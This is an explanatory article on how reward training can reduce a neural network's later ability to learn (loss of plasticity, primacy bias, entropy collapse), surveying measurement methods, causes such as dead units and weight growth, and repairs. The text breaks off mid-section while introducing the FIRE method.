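# When optimizing for reward degrades an agent's own future ability to learn

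## Learning from reward, and what it means to lose the ability to learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go or control robots, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training language models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

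Training for reward can make a program better at its current task but worse at learning later ones. Its neural network may no longer be able to fit new targets (loss of plasticity), or its earliest experience may keep shaping it after better evidence has arrived (primacy bias). It may also settle on the option that looks best before it has tried the others enough to know (premature exploitation), or its behavior may narrow until it does the same thing every time (entropy collapse). Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that standard deep-learning methods gradually get worse at learning when training continues, until they learn no better than a shallow network. Since people mostly change a trained model by training it further, anything that weakens later learning could also make the model harder for people to correct.

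### Agents, policies and rewards

Researchers call the learning program an agent and everything it acts on its environment. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, heating a cold room leads to more reward than heating a warm one, so the policy becomes more likely to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

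The agent's objective is total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weight of later rewards shrinks. A value function estimates the same sum from a given state onward. This estimate matters because a good action often brings no immediate reward. For example, a chess player who sacrifices a piece to win ten moves later gets no reward at the time of the sacrifice but reaches a position of high value.

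In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, the value function or both. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and it learns by changing them. A loss measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, so a gradient step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ for the step size. Training repeats this step many times. How much a step helps depends on the current weights, which are the result of earlier steps, so earlier training can help or hinder later training.

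A value function has no supplied correct values to train on, so the usual method builds its target from the reward just received plus the network's own estimate of the next state's value. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that this target changes whenever the weights used to compute it change, even if the policy and inputs stay fixed. A network in reinforcement learning therefore has to keep overwriting its earlier predictions, which is rare in ordinary supervised learning.

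The agent also produces its own training data. An image classifier trains on whatever pictures its designers give it, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that do not currently look best to find out what they lead to. If it instead exploits, which means taking the action that looks best, it gets more reward now but may get less later than if it had explored.

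### How a language model is trained

A language model fits the same scheme, with the prompt as the state and the answer as the action, but reward comes late in its training. The model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. When Lambert prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about internet gambling law and treaties on plant varieties.

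Developers turn a base model into an assistant with three further methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers and picks up the question-and-answer format. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

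RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Lambert lists other differences from the textbook setting. The policy starts from a capable pretrained model rather than random weights, the reward normally scores a whole answer at once, and the answer normally does not affect which prompt comes next.

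Reward training used to be a finishing step. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, went through it once, after SFT on about 10,000 examples. The open model Tülu 3 added a small RLVR stage of about 10,000 prompts at the end. RLVR then became the center of the process with DeepSeek-R1, where it continued until the model's scores on a range of benchmarks stopped rising, and was followed by more SFT and a second round of reinforcement learning. GLM-5, from 2026, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before a final stage in which it learns from specialist models. A modern model therefore has to keep learning after reward training just to complete its planned training, whether or not people want to correct it afterwards.

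### Measuring the ability to learn

Plasticity is a learner's ability to improve on new data within a fixed training budget. Loss of plasticity is a fall in that ability caused by earlier training. An agent's score on its own task is a poor guide to either, because a score can stall for many reasons. Researchers use a probe task instead:

1. Pause training and copy the learner.
2. Train the copy on a held-out task for a fixed number of steps, recording its loss along the way.
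3. Compute the area under that loss curve. A small area means that the loss fell early.
4. Do the same with a reference learner, either a fresh one with random weights or a copy saved earlier in training.
5. Compare the two areas, discard the copies and resume the original training.

With $A_{\text{now}}$ for the current learner's area and $A_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the loss of plasticity in percent is $100 \times (A_{\text{now}}/A_{\text{ref}} - 1)$.

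Take a probe of 400 steps. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Loss after | 0 steps | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh learner | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 630 |
| Trained learner | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1,075 |

Each area is the sum of four strips 100 steps wide, each as high as the average of the losses at its two ends. For example, the fresh learner's first strip has area $100 \times (4.0 + 2.0)/2 = 300$. The trained learner's area is 71% larger, so by this measure it has lost plasticity. Both learners began at the same loss, so the difference comes entirely from how fast they improved.

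Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran this procedure on language models. They trained on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle they trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured its loss every 95 steps, and compared the area under the loss curve with that from the first cycle. They chose Vietnamese because it is unrelated to the eight training languages, which limits how much a model can carry over. Even so, a model that had just trained on English did consistently better on Vietnamese than one that had just trained on Japanese, and these differences often hid the fairly small effect they were looking for. When they probed more than once a cycle, they had to do so only after languages with similar carry-over.

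Other groups compare only the loss at the end of the budget. Lyle and colleagues define plasticity as $b - \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta_t^*)]$, where $\theta_t^*$ denotes the copy's weights after training on a probe, $\ell$ is its final loss there, and $b$ is a baseline for the probe's difficulty. Subtracting the plasticity of the initial weights cancels $b$, so the result measures change in the learner. Their probes are deliberately arbitrary. The copy has 2,000 steps to fit a rapidly oscillating function made from a random network, and they average over ten such functions. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general definition that also uses the final loss, and subtracts the loss a randomly initialized network reaches with the same training. It shows that many earlier definitions are special cases of this one.

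The area under the probe curve can show slow learning that the final loss misses. Lyle and colleagues found that older networks' probe losses fell more slowly but did not get stuck at a higher level. With a large enough training budget, a slow learner may catch up and reach the same final loss, but the area would still reflect the delay. The budget is therefore part of the definition, and a claim that a model "has lost plasticity" means little without it. The term also does not imply that the loss of plasticity is permanent. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a network can enter a region where optimization is slow and later leave it.

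### What loss of plasticity is not

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills while learning new ones. Testing for it means checking performance on an old task, whereas testing for plasticity means checking how well the network learns a new one. A network can have either problem without the other: it might forget French while learning Vietnamese as fast as ever, or lose plasticity and hardly be able to learn Vietnamese while keeping its French. Remedies for forgetting often work by limiting changes to the network's weights, so they may do nothing for plasticity or even reduce it.

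Overfitting is harder to separate from loss of plasticity, because the literature uses "plasticity" in two senses. Some researchers mean the ability to do well on unseen examples after further training, while others mean the ability to reduce the loss on the training examples themselves. Overfitting to early data is one way to lose plasticity in the first sense, but plasticity in the second sense can be lost without overfitting. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) describes a network that was trained to memorize a sequence of random labelings of handwritten digits. With only 25 passes through the data per task, the network lost plasticity even though it did not overfit the first few tasks. With 400 passes per task, it still lost plasticity, but somewhat later.

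A task may also be too hard. The fresh learner then does badly as well, the two areas are similar, and there is no loss to report. The same comparison guards against inferring from a network's size that it can still learn. A network with a billion weights may be able to represent the solution, yet gradient steps may never reach it if, as Lyle and colleagues put it, all its units are saturated, so that small changes to the weights no longer alter the output. Plasticity concerns what training can reach from the current weights, which can be much less than what the architecture can express.

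An agent can also stop improving because there is little left to gain. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) periodically gave agents new random weights during training but kept their stored experience. This raised the performance of agents that had been held back by their early training. In cheetah-run, a simulated running task, the ordinary agent had plateaued because it already succeeded consistently. After each reset, its score dipped, then returned to about its old level within a few thousand steps.

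### Two hard cases for the definition

An agent may stop changing because its errors are near zero, so its gradients are too, and its weights hardly move. From outside, it looks just like an agent that cannot learn. The probe distinguishes the two by giving the copy something new to fit. If the copy's loss falls as fast as the reference's, the agent can still learn.

The probe also has to be new to the network, though. If the network's predictions on the probe are already nearly right, its area will be small because of what it already knows. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) avoids this by building the targets from the network's own current predictions. For each input $x$, the target is $f_\theta(x) + \sin(\epsilon)$, with $\epsilon$ drawn at random between 0 and $2\pi$. Every network therefore starts with about the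 same error, a mean squared error of roughly one half per output, whatever it learned before. Plasticity is the fraction of that initial loss that a fixed number of steps removes. Because the targets are random, a good result shows that the network can still change its predictions, but not whether it would learn anything structured.

A pretrained model poses the reverse difficulty. In the invented example, a third, pretrained learner might start with a probe loss of 1.0 and go through 0.85, 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.5. It removes half of its initial loss, where the fresh learner removed 85%, so it improves more slowly by any measure. But it also finishes with a lower loss, 0.5 against 0.6, and a smaller area, 290 against 630. It has lost plasticity if we measure the fraction of loss removed, but clearly not if we compare its area with that of a fresh network.

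The two answers address different questions, and neither question is quite the one that matters for language models, because hardly anyone would replace a pretrained model with a random one. Developers need to know whether a particular stretch of training made the model harder to teach, which requires comparing it with an earlier copy. If a model had an area of 250 before reward training and 290 after, its result is 16% worse than before, though still far better than a fresh network's. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw a broadly similar pattern. In their larger models, further pretraining at first reduced the area on Vietnamese, by more than 1.5% in the model with 314 million parameters, and the area started to grow again only later. Useful carry-over and loss of plasticity were presumably both present throughout, and the area reflects only their net effect. A stable area therefore cannot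 rule out some loss of plasticity, and it helps to report the starting loss as well.

### Damage in the learner and damage in the data

In a probe, the experimenter supplies the data, but a reinforcement learning agent has to collect its own. It can therefore stop learning in two ways. The network may be unable to use new data, or the network may still work but the agent's behavior no longer produces data worth learning from. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) calls the second problem coverage, meaning whether the collected data suffice to improve the policy. The usual theoretical guarantees assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which no real agent does.

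Giving a failed agent's experience to a new learner can help show whether the problem lies in the agent or its data. In the primacy bias study, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run, taking nine gradient steps for every step in the environment, and it performed poorly. They then restarted the same algorithm from random weights, with the failed agent's stored experience as its initial data, and its score climbed quickly to near the best attainable. The second agent also gathered experience of its own, so its success can't be attributed to the stored data alone. But that data was evidently good enough to learn from, and the first agent had failed to use it.

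It is also possible to work the other way round and repair the learner while leaving its behavior alone. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, freeze the upper layers of an agent's network, $h_\theta$, and add two identical copies of a new random network, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign:

$$h_{\theta}(x) + h_{\theta'_1}(x) - h_{\theta'_2}(x)$$

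Only the copy with the plus sign, $\theta'_1$, continues to learn, so the number of weights in training stays the same. The two copies cancel at the moment of the change, so the agent's predictions don't change either. The agent does gain a set of fresh weights, and if its score then rises, the old weights were probably hindering its learning.

The agent's learning curves on the Atari games Phoenix and Assault looked much alike, with scores that had stopped rising. The injection doubled the final score on Phoenix but made no difference on Assault, where the score had stalled at around 2,800 points. The researchers found that Assault changes at about that score and starts to require an action that had been irrelevant until then. The agent was not using that action, so its data lacked the action's results, and fresh weights could not make up for that. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues call lost plasticity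 only their best interpretation of the improvements, since something else about the new weights might have helped, and they ran each game with just three random seeds. Still, the difference between the games is hard to explain unless the scores stalled for two separate reasons.

Loss of plasticity is a problem with the learner, and so is primacy bias, at least in its origin. Premature exploitation is a problem with the data. It can happen without a neural network. For example, an agent that keeps a table of average rewards can stop sampling an option after one unlucky try and never find out that it was the best. Entropy collapse is also a data problem, though less clearly. Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and it is zero when one choice is certain. The weights make the choices narrow, but the harm comes from the experience the agent misses as a result.

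Each kind of damage can cause the other. An agent that learns badly behaves badly and so collects poor data, which then hampers its learning further, a vicious circle that Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues describe in their account of primacy bias. The two kinds differ in where the problem starts and which repair would help.

It also affects how people can correct a model. When they use SFT, they write the good answers themselves, so the model needs only a network that can still learn from them. When they use further reinforcement learning, the reward can strengthen only answers that the model produces. A model with a fully plastic network could therefore pass every probe task, yet reinforcement learning could still fail to correct it because it never produces the answer its trainers want to reward.

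## Loss of plasticity: networks that can no longer fit new targets

Neural networks lose plasticity most reliably when training keeps changing what they have to predict. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long sequence of tasks drawn from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each task was to tell two classes apart, and the network kept its weights from one task to the next. It classified 89% of pictures correctly on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, although the later tasks were on average no harder. The researchers also tested a simulated ant that had to keep walking while the friction under its feet changed. With the standard algorithm, the ant walked well at first but badly after many changes.

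A reinforcement learning agent doesn't need anyone to change its task, because it computes its targets from its own changing estimates.

### Why an agent's targets keep moving

A value-based agent estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in state $s$, and it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The best-known agent of this kind is DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen. For each step of stored experience, DQN trains its estimate towards the target

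$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next state and $\theta'$ is an older copy of the network's own weights. The algorithm refreshes this copy at intervals, such as every 1,000 steps, and each refresh changes the targets for all the stored experience at once.

Changes in the policy also change the targets. If an agent usually dies after scoring 10 points, the correct value of the opening screen is 10, ignoring the discount. Once the agent usually scores 1,000 points, the correct value of the same screen is 1,000, so the network has to replace a prediction that used to be correct. The improved agent also reaches new parts of the game, so the network's inputs change too.

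Nikishin, Oh and colleagues isolated this effect with Up n Down, an Atari driving game. They trained an agent for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they collected states and measured how much reward followed. This gave them a series of ordinary prediction problems, in the order a learning agent would meet them. A network that started each problem with fresh weights could fit every one within the 1,000 training steps allowed, but a network that kept its weights took longer and longer, even though the problems were closely related and earlier training might have helped. Poor exploration can't explain the result, since the researchers supplied all the data.

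It is unclear whether changing inputs or changing targets contribute more to the loss of plasticity. Klein and colleagues describe conflicting studies. One found that units go inactive even when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, which suggests that changing targets matter more. Another argued that a network can adjust to new targets by changing only its last layer, whereas new inputs may force it to relearn its internal features. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has a good way to measure how much a learning problem is shifting.

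### Units that stop responding

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $z = w \cdot x + b$, and outputs $h = \max(0, z)$. By the chain rule, the gradient for its incoming weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot x$$

The middle factor is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. For example, a unit with a single input that ranges from 0 to 4, a weight of 2 and a bias of −10 has a sum $z$ between −10 and −2. The middle factor is then 0 for every input, so neither the weight nor the bias receives any gradient, however large the network's error is. The weights leading out of the unit don't change either, because their gradient is proportional to $h$, which is also 0. A unit in this state is called dead, and it can recover only if earlier layers change its inputs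 enough to make $z$ positive, or if something other than the gradient moves its weights.

A unit can also be positive on every input. It still learns, but it has become linear, so the network loses some of its ability to represent complicated patterns. Researchers often use the broader term "dormant" for any unit whose average output is very small compared with the average for its layer.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can kill units. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and takes steps of about $\alpha m / \sqrt{v}$. With the usual settings, each new gradient makes up 10% of $m$, but its square makes up only 0.1% of $v$. Suppose the network has fitted its old targets almost perfectly, so that its gradients are near zero, and the gradient jumps to a steady value $G$ when the targets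 change. After one step, $m = 0.1G$ and $\sqrt{v} \approx 0.032G$, so the step is about $3.2\alpha$. After a dozen steps it is about $6.6\alpha$, compared with $\alpha$ for a gradient that had been steady all along. The steps are largest just after the targets change, and a few oversized steps can push a unit's sum below zero for all inputs.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues produced this failure by training a small network to memorize random labels for handwritten digits and repeatedly reshuffling the labels. With Adam's default settings, training soon diverged and most of the units died, even though a fresh network could have fit each set of labels perfectly. They prevented the collapse by letting $v$, Adam's running average of squared gradients, adapt faster and by adding a larger constant to the denominator of Adam's update. DQN's designers had already used a large constant in their optimizer's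 denominator, apparently because it worked well in practice.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed record of units dying in a game-playing agent. The agent was Rainbow, a descendant of DQN tuned for Atari, and it played five games in rotation, with 20 million frames per visit and no resets. Rainbow did fairly well on its first visit to each game. On later visits it usually learned more slowly and finished lower, and in some games it eventually stopped improving. If it had only forgotten each game, it would have started again as a beginner and relearned it. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues saw similar declines with ten games, with visits of 10 or 50 million frames, and with DQN. Because some of these experiments took 50 days, they ran the main one only five times, and they describe the results as a demonstration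 that such failures can happen.

By the network's tenth visit to Alien in the ten-game rotation, its weights were changing only 20% as much as on the first, although its loss had grown. In an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames, the figure was 75%. In the rotating agent, the gradients had almost vanished, and fewer than 1% of the 512 units in each later layer were active at any time.

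Abbas and colleagues tested whether the inactive units were the cause by replacing each ReLU with a pair, $\max(0, z)$ and $\max(0, -z)$. One of the pair is active unless $z$ is exactly zero. With this change, known as CReLU, the agent still forgot each game between visits, but it relearned all five games to at least its first-visit performance. Agents with ReLU and CReLU did about equally well when they learned a single game from scratch, so a generally better design doesn't explain the improvement.

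The size of the change between tasks also seems to matter. When Abbas and colleagues trained Rainbow on the modes of a single game in rotation, it lost plasticity in Breakout, where some modes let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway it improved with each visit, and in Space Invaders it held steady in all modes but one.

### Weights that grow too large

A network's weights tend to grow during training. In a value-based agent, this may be partly because the targets get larger as the agent improves. The network often encodes a large average value in its weights, even though the bias of its output layer could store it. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so when the network's output is far from a large target, its updates are large and can enlarge the weights further.

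Many modern networks use layer normalization, which rescales the values in a layer to have mean zero and a fixed spread. Multiplying the incoming weights by ten then makes no difference to the output, because the normalization divides the ten out again. The layer is scale-invariant: $f(c\theta) = f(\theta)$ for any positive $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla f(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\nabla f(\theta)$$

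so weights that are $c$ times larger have gradients that are $c$ times smaller. The step is therefore smaller by a factor of $c$, and it is also moving a weight vector that is $c$ times longer. What matters for the output is the step relative to the weights, which has fallen by $c^2$. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call this relative quantity the effective learning rate:

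$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2} \;\text{ for gradient descent,} \qquad \tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|} \;\text{ for Adam}$$

If the weights grow tenfold, the effective step under plain gradient descent falls a hundredfold. Under Adam it falls only tenfold, because Adam divides out the size of the gradient. Most deep reinforcement learning uses Adam or something similar, so the tenfold drop is more realistic, though it is still large and unintended.

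Klein and colleagues describe the opposite problem in networks without normalization, where larger weights can produce larger gradients that destabilize training. Growing weights can therefore make a network learn too slowly or too erratically, depending on its design.

### Features that merge and curvature that disappears

The layers before the last one turn each input into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer combines these into a prediction. If the features of many different states lie almost along one line, the last layer can hardly give those states different values. The effective rank measures how many independent directions the features use. It is the smallest number $k$ such that the $k$ largest singular values (the strengths of the separate directions) make up a share of at least $1 - \delta$ of the total:

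$$\text{srank}_\delta = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \geq 1-\delta\right\}$$

As an invented example, let $\delta = 0.1$. If the singular values are 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first three add up to 18 of the total 20, so the effective rank is 3. If training changes them to 18, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first alone is 18 of the total 20, so the effective rank falls to 1.

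Several studies have found that rank falls as agents get worse at learning. But closer study of agents trained on fixed datasets showed that this relationship depended on the learning rate and the type of unit, and that only a collapse to a very low rank reliably indicated poor learning. Dead units and low rank also tend to occur together, but Klein and colleagues conclude that nobody has established which leads to the other. Rank collapse is correlated with plasticity loss, but whether it causes the loss is still unknown.

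A more general explanation involves the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move in a given direction. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is the curvature along one direction. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a gradient step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha\lambda$, so training is stable only if $\alpha$ is below 2 divided by the largest curvature.

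Suppose the steepest direction has curvature 100 and another has 0.01. The step size has to stay below 0.02. At a safe value of 0.01, the error in the flat direction shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step, so it takes about 7,000 steps to halve. The network can still learn, but it would fail any probe with a budget of 2,000 steps. This fits the slower but still falling probe losses that Lyle, Zheng and colleagues saw in older networks.

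Some researchers emphasize the steep directions of the loss surface and others the flat ones. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues compared two networks that started with the same weights and took steps of the same length. One followed the gradient on changing targets, and the other moved in random directions. Curvature rose in both, but the steepest directions grew much faster in the trained network. Its gradients for different inputs also began to conflict, so that reducing the error on some inputs increased it on others, which did not happen in the randomly moving network. Since the steps were equally long, their direction must have contributed to the damage.

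*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) put forward the competing account that too few directions keep any useful curvature. Prakash, He and colleagues report in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, that when a network is about to fail on a new task, the meaningful curvature directions have already vanished as the task begins, and gradient descent then achieves little. This order of events supports the view that the loss of curvature causes the failure, though it does not rule out a common cause. The two accounts are compatible, since a few very steep directions and many flat ones would together make training especially slow.

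### Which of these are causes

Experiments in which researchers change a network's task have established that these changes can cause plasticity loss. The evidence about what happens inside the network is weaker.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues tried to rule out some of the candidate explanations for plasticity loss. They trained 128 DQN agents on small tasks made from image datasets, varying the task, the images, the optimizer and the random seed. They tracked each agent's plasticity along with its weight norm, weight rank, feature rank and number of inactive units. Each of these four measures correlated positively with plasticity in one learning problem and negatively in another. For example, larger weights were associated with more plasticity loss on small color photographs but slightly less on handwritten digits.

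This is good evidence that none of the four is the cause everywhere. The cause could still differ between problems, with dead units responsible in one and oversized weights in another. A dead ReLU receives no gradient because its derivative is zero, and the CReLU experiment shows that preventing inactivity can preserve learning. Dead units are therefore very likely a cause of the collapse in Rainbow, even if many networks lose plasticity without them. Weight growth necessarily shrinks the effective step in a scale-invariant layer, but how much that matters depends on the network and the task.

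Sharp curvature does not fully explain plasticity loss either. Klein and colleagues discuss an experiment with an optimizer that seeks flatter regions of the loss. The optimizer reduced the largest curvature as intended, but agents that periodically received new random weights earned more reward, even though their curvature was much higher.

Nearly all of this evidence came from agents that reuse old experience, whereas on-policy agents learn only from what their current policy has just done. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) examined PPO (proximal policy optimization), the most common on-policy algorithm, which limits how far each update can change the policy. In the main test, the agent collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in a small maze. Training ran for ten rounds with 100 mazes at a time. Between rounds, the researchers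 shuffled the positions of the inputs, replaced the mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old, depending on the version of the test.

PPO lost plasticity when the researchers shuffled the inputs, and even when they only replaced the mazes with new ones from the same distribution. An agent with fresh weights learned the new mazes better than one that had trained on similar mazes in earlier rounds. When the researchers added mazes instead of replacing them, the previously trained agent kept some advantage in training but did worse than a fresh one on mazes that neither had seen.

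Larger weights and more dead units both correlated with worse performance. When Juliani and Ash included all their measures in one regression, weight size still predicted training performance but the number of dead units did not. On unseen mazes, only the number of dead units remained predictive. The size of the weight changes at each update predicted performance in neither case, in contrast to what Abbas and colleagues had seen in Rainbow. Juliani and Ash suggest that the underlying cause may be how far the weights have moved from their initial distribution. Distance can't be the full explanation, because Lyle, Zheng and colleagues found that random steps did less damage than training steps of the same length.

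### How much it holds agents back

Plasticity injection, which adds fresh weights without changing the agent's predictions, gives a rough measure of how much lost plasticity hurts an agent's performance. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues applied it to a version of DQN on 57 Atari games. It made little difference in many games. In Robotank, for instance, the agent had been learning normally and gained nothing. Over all the games, however, injection produced an aggregate score 20% higher than other repairs that can be applied partway through training did.

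They also varied when they made the change. In Phoenix, making it after 25 million frames already helped. In Space Invaders, agents did equally well whether they received the new weights after 25, 50 or 100 million frames, which suggests that the loss of plasticity began to matter only around 100 million. The benefit was greater at higher learning rates and with more gradient steps per frame, and smaller in larger networks. The researchers used the best result from the three injection times to estimate the gain in each game, so those gains are probably somewhat too high.

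Larger networks lose less plasticity, but size alone may not solve the problem. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues widened their networks until the models no longer fit on one graphics processor. Plasticity loss shrank steadily but did not disappear, even on simple image tasks. These networks were tiny compared with language models, and the trend may or may not continue at that scale.

### Adding fresh units and restraining the weights

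Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues developed, replaces units that have stopped being useful. It scores each unit by its activity and the size of its outgoing weights. At regular intervals, it resets the small fraction of units with the lowest scores, giving them new random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero. A new unit therefore has no effect on the output until training changes its outgoing weights. A counter protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful.

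Dohare and colleagues concluded that gradient descent alone is not enough and that only algorithms that keep adding this kind of random variety maintain plasticity indefinitely, which looks too strong as a general rule. CReLU adds no randomness, yet it preserved Rainbow's ability to learn for all ten visits. Weight decay isn't random either, and it helped in all three of Juliani and Ash's maze experiments. But ten visits or ten rounds are far fewer than 2,000 tasks, so some of these repairs might eventually fail. Continual backpropagation also has a drawback, since it has to store and update extra information about every unit at every gradient step.

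Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda \|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls all the weights towards zero and stops them from growing without limit. If $\lambda$ is too small it does little, and if it is too large it interferes with learning, which is a common problem in value-based agents. A variant called regenerative regularization pulls the weights towards their initial values instead. Another, soft shrink-and-perturb, mixes in a little fresh randomness after every gradient step:

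$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\theta + \beta\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

In this formula, $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is a newly drawn set of random weights. Juliani and Ash used $\beta = 10^{-6}$. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient would still keep about 37% of its original value after a million steps, so training has time to restore useful knowledge. Both variants worked well in the mazes and in CoinRun, a platform game. They also raised the scores of agents playing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare.

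Other repairs failed to transfer from value-based agents to PPO. CReLU helped when the mazes changed but not when the inputs did. Plasticity injection, which had doubled an agent's score on one game, did worse than no repair in the maze experiments. The two tests differed slightly, because Juliani and Ash applied injection only to the final layers that output the policy and value, whereas Nikishin, Oh and colleagues had renewed the last two of five layers.

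### Normalizing layers and raising the learning rate again

Researchers adopted layer normalization, already common in supervised learning, to counter plasticity loss. For each input, it subtracts the layer's mean from the values $z$ and divides by their standard deviation before the units apply their ReLU. This keeps the values centered, so they are less likely to all drift below zero. It can also revive dead units. A dead unit outputs zero, but its $z$ still affects every other unit in the layer through the mean and standard deviation, so some gradient reaches its weights.

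Lyle, Zheng and colleagues added only layer normalization to a DQN-type agent. Scores improved across the 57 Atari games, although the researchers note that better plasticity may not be the only reason. The method adds little computation, but it has drawbacks. In the maze study, it preserved agents' ability to learn the training mazes, but when inputs were shuffled, these agents did worse on unseen mazes than agents without any repair. It also makes layers scale-invariant, so growing weights reduce the effective learning rate.

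Rescaling each layer's weights to their original length after every update remedies this side effect, because the effective learning rate then depends only on the rate that the researchers set. In 2025, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues also raised the effective learning rate again during training, which they call re-warming. The idea came from grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later answers new ones correctly.

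Researchers trained a small network to add numbers modulo 117, showing it 20% of all possible pairs. Such networks typically fit their training pairs within about 1,000 steps while still failing on the rest. After several hundred thousand steps at a low learning rate, the researchers raised the rate to 0.01, and the network soon solved the unseen pairs too. Raising the rate to only 0.001 did not work. The network had kept the ability to reorganize its features, but the earlier updates had been too small to reorganize them.

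The same approach worked on photographs. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of an image dataset for 70 passes and then on all of it for another 70. Normally, networks that start with a small sample end up less accurate on new images. With re-warming and weights of constant length, all three groups reached the same accuracy. Re-warming was less effective when the weights' length could vary.

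Raising the learning rate again after lowering it, or re-warming, was riskier in reinforcement learning, because a high rate can ruin an agent's value estimates. When DQN took many gradient steps per frame, repeated re-warming improved scores in several games but made training unstable in others, such as Seaquest. The best results came from raising and lowering the rate for the first 40 million frames and then keeping it low. With fewer gradient steps per frame, repeated re-warming ended at about the same score as one gradual decrease. Re-warming therefore seems to help most when the network would otherwise get stuck with poor features early in training.

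### Resetting the shape of the weights

Much of the earlier work targeted a single symptom, such as dead units. In 2026, Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, proposed an operation that addresses several together. A weight matrix $W$ stretches some directions of its input and shrinks others. FIRE looks for the closest matrix that does neither:

$$\min_{\tilde W} \|W - \tilde W\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde W^\top \tilde W = I$$

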